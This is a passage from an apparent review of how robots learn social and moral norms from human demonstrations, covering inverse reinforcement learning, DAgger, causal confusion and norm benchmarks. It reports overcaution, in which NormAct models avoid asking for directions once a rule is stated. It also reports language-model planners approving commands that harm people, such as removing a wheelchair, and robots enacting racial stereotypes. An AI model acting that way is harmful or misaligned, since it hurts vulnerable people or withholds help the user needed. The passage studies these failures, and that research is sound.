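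Glazier and colleagues tested this on a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal. The agent loses 4 points for a straight step, about 5.7 for a diagonal one and 50 for breaking a constraint, and it earns 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten fails and sends the agent in a random direction, which the earlier method could not handle. They report that their program recovers constraints about as well as the best earlier methods. As in Pac-Man, the experimenters knew the right answer and could check the result against it. But the constraints are soft, so an agent does better to cross a forbidden square, with its 50-point penalty, than to take 13 extra straight steps around it and lose 52.

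*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to derive a firm limit for a robot arm from human behaviour. The researchers wanted a robot to keep a cup of water away from a laptop without anyone having to spill water on one. They recorded seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, of a person carrying one object around another in a natural, careful way. Software measured the distance between the objects in each frame.

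The system combines those distances with general knowledge from a language model. ChatGPT 5 rated the risk of about 60,000 pairs of household objects on a scale from 1 to 5. For a pair of objects φ at distance d, the system calculates

viability = P(closer than d | safe, φ) × P(safe | φ)

The first factor comes from the videos. If people carrying a cup spent hardly any time within 15 cm of a laptop, this factor is small at that distance. The second comes from the language model and covers pairs that the videos don't show. Suppose the cup was within 15 cm of the laptop for 20% of the time, and the language model gives the pair a 50% chance of being safe. Ignoring a small correction for distance, viability at 15 cm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Chen and colleagues set a minimum viability of 0.1 in their robot trials, so an ordinary path planner would treat everything within 15 cm of the laptop as an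 obstacle. The distance came partly from how people behaved, but the researchers made it a constraint by choosing the threshold.

Fourteen people rated how risky the robot's movements looked in 16 experiments, giving 224 ratings for each method. The methods included a person steering the robot by remote control and two policies that had learned from about 30 demonstrations, one a vision-language-action model and the other a network called Diffusion Policy.

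| Method | Best rating | Best or second-best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk with a path planner | 134 | 196 |
| Person steering the robot | 62 | 191 |
| Vision-language-action model | 13 | 31 |
| Diffusion Policy | 14 | 29 |

The learned risk model did far better than the two policies that learned movements directly from demonstrations. But it also had a planner that could already avoid obstacles and 60,000 ratings from a language model, so the result doesn't show that inferring a limit is always better than copying. Much of what the risk model learned from people came from their writing, through the language model, rather than from their conduct. It also received more than twice as many top ratings as the human operator. That may reflect the question raters were asked as much as the robot's behaviour, since a robot that keeps unnecessarily far from everything will look safe to someone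 rating risk.

### Norms that a person can read

All these methods leave the engineers with weights, penalties or distances. A program can also search for a norm written in linear temporal logic, the notation that Kasenberg and Scheutz used for their vacuum robot. In that notation, the corridor norm is

G ¬between

G means "at all future times", ¬ means "not", and "between" is true when the robot is between two people talking. The formula G (between → alarm) adds an exception, allowing the robot to be there only while an alarm is sounding.

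One simple way to choose between such formulas is to reward a good fit and penalise length:

score = log P(demonstrations | formula) − λ × length of the formula

Suppose the ten people who cut through all did so while an alarm was sounding, and the other 90 took the detour when there was no alarm. A fixed penalty for cutting through, which ignores the alarm, gives the recordings a log-probability of −32.5. A rule that forbids cutting through except during an alarm raises this to about −0.5, because it makes the 90 detours certain, and without the norm the model already expects 95% of people to take the short route. The program will choose this longer formula unless λ, the weight on formula length, is very large. The robot then has a firm rule with one exception, which a person can read and object to. If the recordings don't include the alarm, the program will instead learn a penalty that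 can be outweighed.

Where norms conflict, the robot also needs to know how important each one is. Kasenberg and Scheutz had set these weights by hand, and in *Inverse norm conflict resolution* (2018) they proposed learning them from demonstrations. The program looks for weights under which the best norm-following policy resembles what the demonstrator did:

weights = the w that minimises D(demonstrator's policy, policy for w)

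D measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they give to actions. In the vacuum robot example, a demonstrator waits for the puddle to dry, accepting a penalty of 2.97 for neglected cleaning. This shows that she gives damage to the robot a weight above 2.97, but she would act the same whether the weight were 3 or 200. To narrow it down, the program would need to see her in situations where avoiding damage carries a larger penalty.

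In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) taught a real two-armed robot called Baxter which objects it could pick up or throw away. Baxter learned from permissions and corrections, such as "No Baxter, that's mine!", and not from watching people handle each other's belongings. It learned readable rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that the robot may not throw away anything that belongs to someone.

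When someone forbids an action, the program looks for a rule that covers the case without covering things the robot may do. When someone permits an action, the program narrows any rule that would have forbidden it. The program also accepts rules stated outright, but assumes the speaker may have left out a condition.

A correction can be ambiguous. A robot might already have a rule against throwing away people's things when someone stops it from throwing away a block it had treated as unowned. Either the block has an owner or there is another rule. If the current rules conflict with more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions the robot has received, Baxter's software looks for a new rule. Otherwise it keeps the rules and uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability that the block belongs to someone.

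Tan and colleagues first tested the program in a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, averaging each result over 100 trials. When the program had permissions for every block and complete ownership information, the rules it learned were right 99.5% of the time. When it had permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, they were right 76% of the time. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58%. In a second test, a simulated person corrected each mistake while the robot cleared away all the blocks it was allowed to throw out. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing.

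After one correction about a red object, the real Baxter robot left the other red objects alone because it predicted that they belonged to the same person. When a second person told it to throw one of them away, it refused and apologised. He then claimed that the object was his alone, and Baxter threw it away. The robot had learned a norm about property from what people told it, but it had no way to tell whether someone was lying about what he owned.

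## What demonstrations fail to show

Baxter learned to leave people's things alone because people told it when it went wrong. Recordings of good conduct contain no such corrections, so a robot that learns only from them has to infer what it must not do. Several objections to learning from demonstration concern this kind of missing information. Others concern whether people's conduct is the right standard for a robot, and these would remain even if the recordings showed everything.

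### Forbidden or never needed

Suppose engineers record 1,000 shifts by good carers, and no carer ever opens a resident's bedside drawer. The engineers can't tell from the recordings whether the carers regard the drawers as private or just never needed anything from them.

The more often people would do something if they were free to, the more its absence from demonstrations suggests a norm against it. Under the corridor model, 95% of people would cut between the talkers if no norm stopped them, so even one detour is good evidence of a norm. But suppose carers who felt free to open drawers would do so on one shift in a thousand. Even without a ban, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no opened drawer in 1,000 shifts, so a robot that started with a 50% estimate that there was a ban would raise that estimate to only about 73%. Recordings provide no evidence about acts that only a robot would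 have a reason to try, such as waiting all night in a resident's doorway to save power.

A policy cloned from demonstrations rarely does what nobody demonstrated, and engineers can make it avoid such acts altogether. That is sensible for drawers that no demonstrator opened, but it would also stop the robot from using the fire exit in a fire if there was no fire during the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning gives less protection, because the robot looks for the actions that score best under the reward function it inferred, including actions that nobody demonstrated.

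A better reply is to add negative examples. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, describe a chess program that learns by copying good players and studying bad ones to avoid their mistakes. Nobody will demonstrate a harmful act, such as dropping a resident, on a real person, but engineers can stage violations in a simulator or let people correct the robot, as they corrected Baxter. Somebody then has to label each example as bad, so the robot no longer learns the norm from good conduct alone.

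### Small errors that add up

A cloned policy's errors also lead the robot into situations that the demonstrators never encountered. Suppose the robot in the corridor drifts 20 cm towards the talkers. If no demonstrator walked there, the policy's next prediction is less reliable, and the robot may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. If a policy makes mistakes at an average rate of ε in the situations the demonstrators met, then over a task of T steps

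expected mistakes ≤ T²ε

If a robot makes ten decisions a second for one minute, T is 600. If it gets one decision in 10,000 wrong and its mistakes don't affect later steps, it will make an average of 0.06 mistakes per trip, whereas the bound allows an average of up to 36. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step. The same average error rate then means a 6% chance of a mistake on that step, and a robot that never recovers gets all 600 steps wrong, which averages to 36 mistakes per trip.

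The best-known remedy is to collect corrective demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their method DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the robot act on it, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each of them.
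4. Add her answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The data now include situations where the robot is 20 cm too close to the talkers, along with the right way to back off. If the retrained policy errs at a rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the expected extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is five steps, the expected extra cost of the one-minute trip is at most 0.3 steps instead of 36. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

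The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. A robot that drifts off course can return, but no demonstrator can undo knocking over a frail woman, and u may then be as large as the whole task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, asking the demonstrator doesn't improve on quadratic growth. The method also requires a half-trained robot to act, although the demonstrator can take the controls some of the time.

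Theorists disagree about how much of this trouble is unavoidable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain behaviour cloning can keep the growth of error linear in the length of the task when it uses the logarithmic loss given earlier. Their proof assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and that one policy governs every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones did no worse on longer tasks.

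Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. A program can copy a choice between "left" and "right" exactly, but it can only approximate a steering angle. They prove that if the demonstrator and the program imitating it are both smooth and deterministic, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a machine that damps out disturbances by itself. In the system they built to show this, a policy that did nothing eventually outperformed every learned one.

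Robots steer with continuous actions, so the more pessimistic result seems more relevant to them. But Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around it, some of which engineers already use. Errors shrank when the policy carried out four or eight predicted actions in a row before predicting again, and when it was a diffusion policy, which can represent several different ways of acting. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. Compounding error is therefore the easiest of the objections to address. It still matters for norms because good carers seldom bump into anyone, so their recordings rarely show what to do afterwards.

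### The wrong cue

A policy can reproduce every demonstration and still rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian instead, and it drives better.

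They also cite another team's experiment in the video game GTA V, in which some networks received a record of the car's recent path and others didn't. The networks with this record predicted recorded driving better. But when they drove, they averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the others, and covered only about half the distance.

A care robot could learn a norm from demonstrations but tie it to the wrong cue. Suppose all the recordings come from morning rounds, when the corridor lights are on and carers knock before they enter. The robot may learn to knock only when the lights are on, and walk straight in at night. More recordings of morning rounds wouldn't reveal the fault, because the wrong cue predicts knocking in all of them.

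de Haan and colleagues propose to train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets. The program then looks for situations in which different subsets lead to different actions, and asks the expert about those. A dark corridor would be one of them, and the answer "knock" would rule out the lights. A second version of the method needs no expert, since it runs the candidate policies and keeps the one that earns the most reward. That doesn't help with a norm, unless somebody has already written a reward for following it.

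According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), tests of this method used simplified environments in which the experimenters had planted the false cue. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a different remedy, which uses records of where the demonstrators looked to discourage the network from relying on anything else. This should help when the relevant cue is visible, such as a pedestrian, but a record of where a carer looks won't show that she knocks out of respect for privacy.

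Inferring a reward doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* describes a study in which reward functions were learned from people's rankings of robot behaviour. The learned rewards depended on wrong cues in all three robot tasks, even when people had supplied many comparisons.

### Values and mistakes

Even good carers make mistakes, and the recordings don't mark them. Suppose a carer disinfects her hands before eight visits in ten and skips it before the other two because she is in a hurry. A robot has to learn from this when to disinfect its gripper, but at least three explanations fit everything she does.

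| What she wants | How well she acts on it | What a robot with the same aim should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean hands on every visit | Well, but she forgets when she hurries | Disinfect every time |
| Clean hands, unless she is in a hurry | Perfectly | Skip it when in a hurry |
| To spread germs | Very badly | Never disinfect |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone does not determine her preferences. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes all her biases and lapses. For any behaviour and any proposed reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

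Recording more demonstrations doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the robot already knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation. In the corridor example, the robot could work out the size of the penalty from detours of different lengths only because the formula for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) already specified how people turn rewards into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a demonstrator's conduct is not the right one. If a reward and a planner explain what she does, then so do the opposite reward and the opposite planner, and the two added minus signs barely lengthen the explanation. Supposing that she has no aims and just does what she does is simpler still. The explanation most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify how often and when haste makes her forget.

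They answer that engineers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Maximum-entropy IRL already includes one, that people choose better options more often, and this is enough to reject the idea that the carer wants to spread germs. But the method also treats departures from the best option as random. The carer's departures follow a pattern, so it would probably infer that she cares less about hygiene when she is busy.

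Engineers could ask her, and she would probably say that she ought to disinfect every time. Relying on her answer requires the further assumption that her words are a better guide than her lapses, which is reasonable but not established by anything in her conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem, which is that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further premise.

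### What people do and what they ought to do

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson object to deriving a machine's values from people's behaviour and preferences because, as Hume argued, facts about what people do or prefer don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Suppose most of the staff in a care home discuss residents in front of them as if they weren't there. A robot that learned to do the same would have learned the staff's behaviour accurately, but it would humiliate the residents.

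Génova and colleagues make a similar objection to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked the public whom a driverless car should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone. They suggest that parents would be furious if a government told schools to teach children to imitate the majority. They also ask who belongs in the sample. Researchers who leave out sadists must already have an ethical standard for choosing the teachers before they collect any data. The same is true of engineers who record only carers with good references.

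This problem is more serious for moral norms than for social ones. What is polite depends largely on what the members of a group expect of one another. If everyone in an office is happy with a passing distance of half a metre, no further fact could prove them all wrong. Engineers therefore need to assume only that a robot should follow harmless local customs, and can learn the rest by observation. They still have to distinguish what people expect from what people do, since drivers who break the speed limit may condemn others for it. Observing what people expect is not enough for moral norms, because everyone in a care home could be wrong about when it is right to restrain a resident.

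Written rules need the same defence, since a rule isn't right just because a programmer wrote it. Génova and colleagues accept this and object to both approaches. They think programmed and trained robots both end up following a code mechanically, whereas ethics requires critical thinking and good will. If they are right, no robot can be ethical in their sense, but their objection doesn't help a care home choose between a programmed robot and a trained one.

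One advantage of a written rule is that people can read it and dispute it. In 2017, Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz objected that a reward function learned from behaviour is not a norm that a robot can state or that people can hold it to. If someone asked the corridor robot why it walked between two people, its records would show that the detour would have taken six seconds and that cutting through carried a penalty of 5.2 points. They would not include an admission that it had broken a norm, or an excuse such as being late. Arnold and his co-authors also argue that a score for the present situation can't capture norms that depend on the past, such as returning what one has borrowed.

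This objection is strong when a robot learns rewards or network weights, but it is a weak argument against learning in general because programs can also learn readable rules, as Baxter's program did.

### Different standards for robots

Learning from people also assumes that the right conduct for a person is the right conduct for a robot. In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested whether people judge the two by the same standard. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, they described a runaway train that was about to kill four miners. Either a repairman or a repair robot could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

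Three more studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) found the same asymmetry, but people judged robots that looked more human much as they judged humans. People also don't just want robots to save the largest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments in which 3,752 participants thought better of a robot that saved one innocent accident victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference.

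If people blame a robot for holding back where they would excuse a nurse, recordings of nurses will sometimes teach it the wrong behaviour. These dilemmas are unlike a care robot's usual work, but the norms for everyday tasks probably also differ between robots and people. A resident may be happy for a nurse to help her undress but object to a robot with a camera doing so. Engineers can partly address this by recording people who steer a robot, as in SCAND, because the people nearby then respond to a robot. They can also ask residents what they would accept. Neither method shows that the residents' standards are right, so the is-ought objection still applies.

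Ethicists might set different standards from the public. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 ordinary adults and 22 ethics experts about deception in two scenarios. In one, an older adult was learning to sort pills, and a deception might keep her going when she got frustrated. In the other, a child was playing the board game Connect Four against an adult or a robot, who could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. The public gave their own opinions, while the ethicists said what each of five ethical theories implied.

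When the older adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public was significantly less willing to accept deception over the pills than over the game. The ethicists' answers showed the same difference under utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics, but not under social justice theory. When each had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care.

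This is thin evidence of a gap between the public and ethicists, because Chen and colleagues compared the two scenarios, not the two groups. It also rests on very few respondents. After a single mistake, the p-values correspond to six ethicists who answered the two scenarios differently under the ethics of care and five under Kantian ethics, so one respondent separated a significant result from an insignificant one. The survey does show that anyone who consults ethicists must still choose a theory, since the same ethicists gave different answers under different theories. They were also unsure what a theory implied in 22% of answers about the pills and 38% about the game.

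### Learned stereotypes

Robots sometimes learn behaviour that hardly anyone would defend. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that picked up blocks with photographs of faces on them. They gave it commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". A photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have done nothing. Instead, it chose Black men as criminals and Latino men as janitors about 10% more often than it chose white men for either. When told to pack a doctor, it was less likely to choose women than men.

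The robot's stereotypes came from CLIP, not from anything people had demonstrated to it. CLIP, a network in the robot's software, had learned to match images with captions from the internet. Vision-language-action models also build on networks trained on internet data, so filming only considerate demonstrators doesn't guarantee that a robot will behave considerately.

Researchers later tested language models that plan a robot's actions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Rumaisa Azeem, Hundt and colleagues report that every model they tested approved at least one command that could seriously harm someone. Most accepted a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. One model suggested that a robot should show disgust on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. The researchers tested the models'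 answers, not physical robots, and developers have since replaced the models.

Engineers can rebalance the data, or train a robot to refuse such commands. But to do either, they have to decide which patterns in people's behaviour are prejudices. As Génova and colleagues point out, a bias is wrong whatever the majority thinks, so engineers can't identify it by surveying the majority.

### Learning from ethical mistakes

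Tubert considers whether robots could overcome their teachers' faults as children do. A child first learns not to lie, and later learns that a lie may be right if it saves a life. She may also grow up to be morally better than the people around her. But Tubert doubts that anyone can develop such judgement without the chance to choose wrongly, and people hardly give robots that chance. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline for racist posts, while people who post racist comments stay on social media. Uber's self-driving cars had to leave San Francisco's streets for a time after running red lights.

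Tubert thinks this intolerance is reasonable. People value human freedom enough to tolerate a lot of wrongdoing to preserve it, and they jail criminals rather than brainwash them. A robot has no such freedom to protect. Parents also stop being responsible for their children at some point, but it is unclear when a manufacturer would stop being responsible for a robot that learned something nobody predicted.

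Tubert's dilemma between codifying ethics and letting machines learn from ethical mistakes is less strict than it sounds, because a robot can make many of its mistakes in a simulator or, like a student nurse, under the supervision of a carer who can stop it. But a simulator can detect a mistake only if someone has specified what counts as one. Collisions are easy to specify, but for humiliation the engineers would have to describe what humiliates people, or let the robot practise on residents and rely on their complaints.

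## Picking up unstated social and cultural norms

Nobody has written down most of what annoys or humiliates people in a care home. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new staff member who has to find out where she can walk without disturbing residents, when she may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. She learns by watching others and noticing when they correct her. A robot working there would have to learn in much the same way.

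To pick up an unstated norm, a robot has to notice that one applies to what it is about to do, infer what the norm requires, judge how widely it holds, and revise its understanding when practice changes. For example, a robot might rearrange chairs before tea in a common room where only Anna, one of the residents, ever sits in the armchair by the window. The robot has to notice that moving this chair might matter. It then has to work out, from several kinds of evidence that can all mislead, whether others avoid the chair because it is Anna's or because it is draughty, and whether visitors have to leave it free too. If Anna moves out, the robot should stop treating the chair as hers.

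| Evidence | What the robot observes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regular conduct | Nobody else sits in the armchair | The others may just dislike the draught |
| Disapproval | Residents stare when a visitor sits there | They may be staring at her muddy boots |
| A sign | There is a "Reserved" card on the chair | The card may be left over from last week's concert |
| An explanation | A carer says that the chair is Anna's | The carer may be new, or may be stating her own preference |

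### Noticing that a norm applies

People seem to recognise which norms apply in a place with little effort, because the place brings them to mind. Someone in a library keeps her voice down even if nobody else is there. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) call this norm activation in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*. They measured it with photographs of eight everyday scenes, including a restaurant, a beach and a boardroom. Each of 119 people saw four scenes and typed what they were supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there.

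The researchers then listed the ten most common answers for each scene. Of the things people were supposed to do, 87.5% appeared on the list for only one scene, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions. People also came up with fewer prohibitions and agreed less about them. Malle and colleagues suggest that a scene directly brings to mind what one should do there, whereas people think of a prohibition mainly when they consider the forbidden action.

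A robot could copy this arrangement. When it entered the dining room, it would load the few things people are supposed to do there and check prohibitions only against the actions it was considering. That would ease the problem in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, where each extra norm doubles the number of combinations to compare. But the robot would need some prohibitions people never think about, because its planner may consider actions that no person would.

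AI models that plan a robot's actions often fail to notice norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that take images as well as text: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each planned the actions of a simulated robot in 550 scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The model received a picture from the robot's viewpoint, a second picture with numbered objects, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, such as taking an object or speaking to someone. In one task, the robot is visiting a friend's house and has to find his ball, which is in somebody else's bedroom. In another, it has to mop a floor, and should put the mop back afterwards. The goal never mentioned the norm, but the picture contained evidence for it. The researchers checked that the robot could achieve the goal and follow the norm in every scene.

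The models achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. In nearly half of all trials (779 of 1,650), they achieved the goal but broke the norm, and they never put the mop back.

A broad reminder, such as an instruction to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. So the models could often follow a norm once they were told about it. With the exact rule, they put the mop back half the time and respected the private bedroom in 71.3% of trials instead of 0.7%.

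Stating the rule also made some models too cautious. In one task, the robot is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the exact rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the robot both complied and asked someone fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule stated, the robot complied in half the trials by not asking anyone.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help. In the examples here, the robot's task is to reach a bin across a road.

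| Help given | Example | Goal achieved | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad reminder | Follow traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Exact rule | Use the crosswalk | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the scene | There is a marked crossing on the way to the bin | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| General norms | Five entries retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
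| Generated cue | A hint that a small trained model wrote from the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the rule, while general norms from NormBank, a database of about 150,000 entries, barely helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model has enough general information about norms but mainly fails to identify which parts of a scene matter. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the descriptions because the people who wrote them had already picked out the relevant facts. One description tells the model to consider whether it should enter the bedroom even though the door is open, which comes close to stating the norm. Nobody checked whether the norms retrieved from NormBank were relevant, so better retrieval might have helped more.

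The generated cue is a fairer test because the small model had to find the relevant facts by itself. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When it could see the goal but not the picture, Gemini's compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%.

All the scenes are short and synthetic, and the scores reflect one team's idea of good manners. Developers have since released newer models. Li and colleagues tested some of them, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on the different problem of working out norms the models could not have known beforehand.

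### Inferring what the norm requires

In Li and colleagues' simulation, a newcomer enters a place such as a café or a clothes shop, laid out as a grid, with five to nine others in it. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. The researchers also impose a hidden norm, picked from 50 arbitrary ones. For example, everyone may have to leave by a certain door, visit a marked area before sitting down, or queue in a zigzag. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then runs more errands in the same place and in a new one.

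The best model completed its errand without breaking the norm in 55.3% of test runs. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after getting a red cross themselves, but they learned little from seeing others get one. A robot with this weakness would have to offend residents itself to learn what offends them.

Real disapproval is also much harder to read than a red cross, and how much a robot can learn from it depends on how openly people show it. As a rough calculation, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the armchair is Anna's and that the others are just avoiding a draught, and a visitor sits in it. If residents visibly react to 60% of breaches, and stare for unrelated reasons 5% of the time, a stare raises the probability that the chair is Anna's to 92%, and no reaction lowers it to 30%. In a politer home, where residents react to only 10% of breaches, no reaction lowers it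 to just 49%, so the robot learns almost nothing from their silence.

Even a clear reaction doesn't show a robot which part of its conduct was wrong. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reading the Room*, using language models that exchange text rather than robots. A newcomer joined a group discussing difficult exam questions. The others refused to share their reasoning unless the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, and newcomers copied these along with the norm.

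To make copying a disadvantage, the researchers then limited the newcomers' messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers kept copying, and both their accuracy and their compliance with the norm fell steeply. Young children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children did so less when it put them at a disadvantage.

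A robot could vary one part of its conduct at a time to find the offending part, but each test might offend someone again. Asking is often simpler. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a humanoid robot called Pepper that asks its human partner, in each new scene, which of its actions are obligatory or forbidden. Pepper stores each norm with two numbers between 0 and 1. The lower number represents how strongly the answers support the norm, and the upper number represents how far they leave it possible. Pepper updates both numbers as it receives more answers. Asking works less well for norms that people can't put into words.

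### Habits and silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a program inferring the purpose of a job from how people do it can make a mistake by leaving out everything that seems pointless. The paper distinguishes important rules, where one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, from "silly rules", where it doesn't. A speed limit is important in this sense, and a dress code is silly. The paper stresses that silly rules may mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

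One example is an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. If the system kept only the steps that make an arrow work, it would probably leave out smoking the feathers and so break an Awá norm.

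The way the Awá treat the one man who does things differently is evidence that this is a norm and not just a habit. They mock his arrows, which are 2.3 metres long and have bright feathers. However, he is also the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, so they may mock them partly because they already regard him as an outsider.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think groups have silly rules because these let members find out, with little to lose, whether people will enforce the important ones. They simulated groups of 100, whose members met in random pairs while a third party had the chance to break a rule. When the rule was important, one member of the pair gained 1 point if the other was willing to punish violations, and lost 1 point if not. If we ignore small losses, members could therefore expect to gain by staying in the group only if more than half of it were punishers.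 They could leave whenever they expected to lose.

In one experiment, 60% of members were punishers, but members were very unsure how many there were. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, and showing that one would punish was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups survived, with about 50 members each on average. When silly rules were rarer, the groups that survived did so only after losing most of their members. In another experiment, only 40% were punishers, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden. A 2020 follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

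If real groups work like this, robots that ignore pointless rules could make it harder for people to tell whether others still enforce the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open. Because their simulated people are extremely simple, the possibility is at most a reason for caution. The researchers also warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. In a fire, for example, the robot should push Anna's armchair out of the way.

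### How widely a norm holds

The distinction between important and silly rules also helps a robot guess whether a norm will hold elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to differ between places only for a reason, whereas silly rules can differ without one. A robot that moves to another care home can therefore expect people there to object if it blocks a fire exit, but should not expect them to keep the window seat free.

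In Malle's photographs, about half of the common prohibitions appeared in more than one scene, but few of the prescriptions did. This suggests that a prohibition a robot learns in one place is more likely to apply in another than a prescription is. However, there were only eight scenes, all of them public places.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) attaches norms to institutions, such as a store, and points out that shoppers also follow general norms, such as not bumping into people. A care robot could likewise record whether a norm holds everywhere, in this home, in this room or only for Anna. But a robot that has watched 1,000 meals in one home can easily overestimate how widely a norm applies, because it hasn't seen meals in other homes. Signs and explanations can also leave a norm's scope unclear. For example, a card on a chair doesn't show whether visitors have to obey it tomorrow.

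### When practice changes

Norms also change. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) lists continuous updating as one of four basic properties of the human norm system. A robot that gives all its observations equal weight updates slowly. Suppose it has seen visitors wear face masks on 1,000 visits, and then the home drops its mask rule. After 100 visits without masks, its records still show masks on 91% of visits. If each visit instead counts 2% less than the one after it, the figure falls below half after 35 visits without masks.

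But a robot that forgets faster may drop a norm that the staff still expect visitors to follow, for example if visitors neglect to wear masks during one busy fortnight. The robot should also watch how people react. If nurses keep handing out masks at the door, the norm still holds.

Signs go out of date too. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an "emergency vehicles only" sign that may no longer matter once the emergency is over. Unless a robot knows the reason for a sign, it can't tell when that reason no longer applies and will keep obeying the sign.

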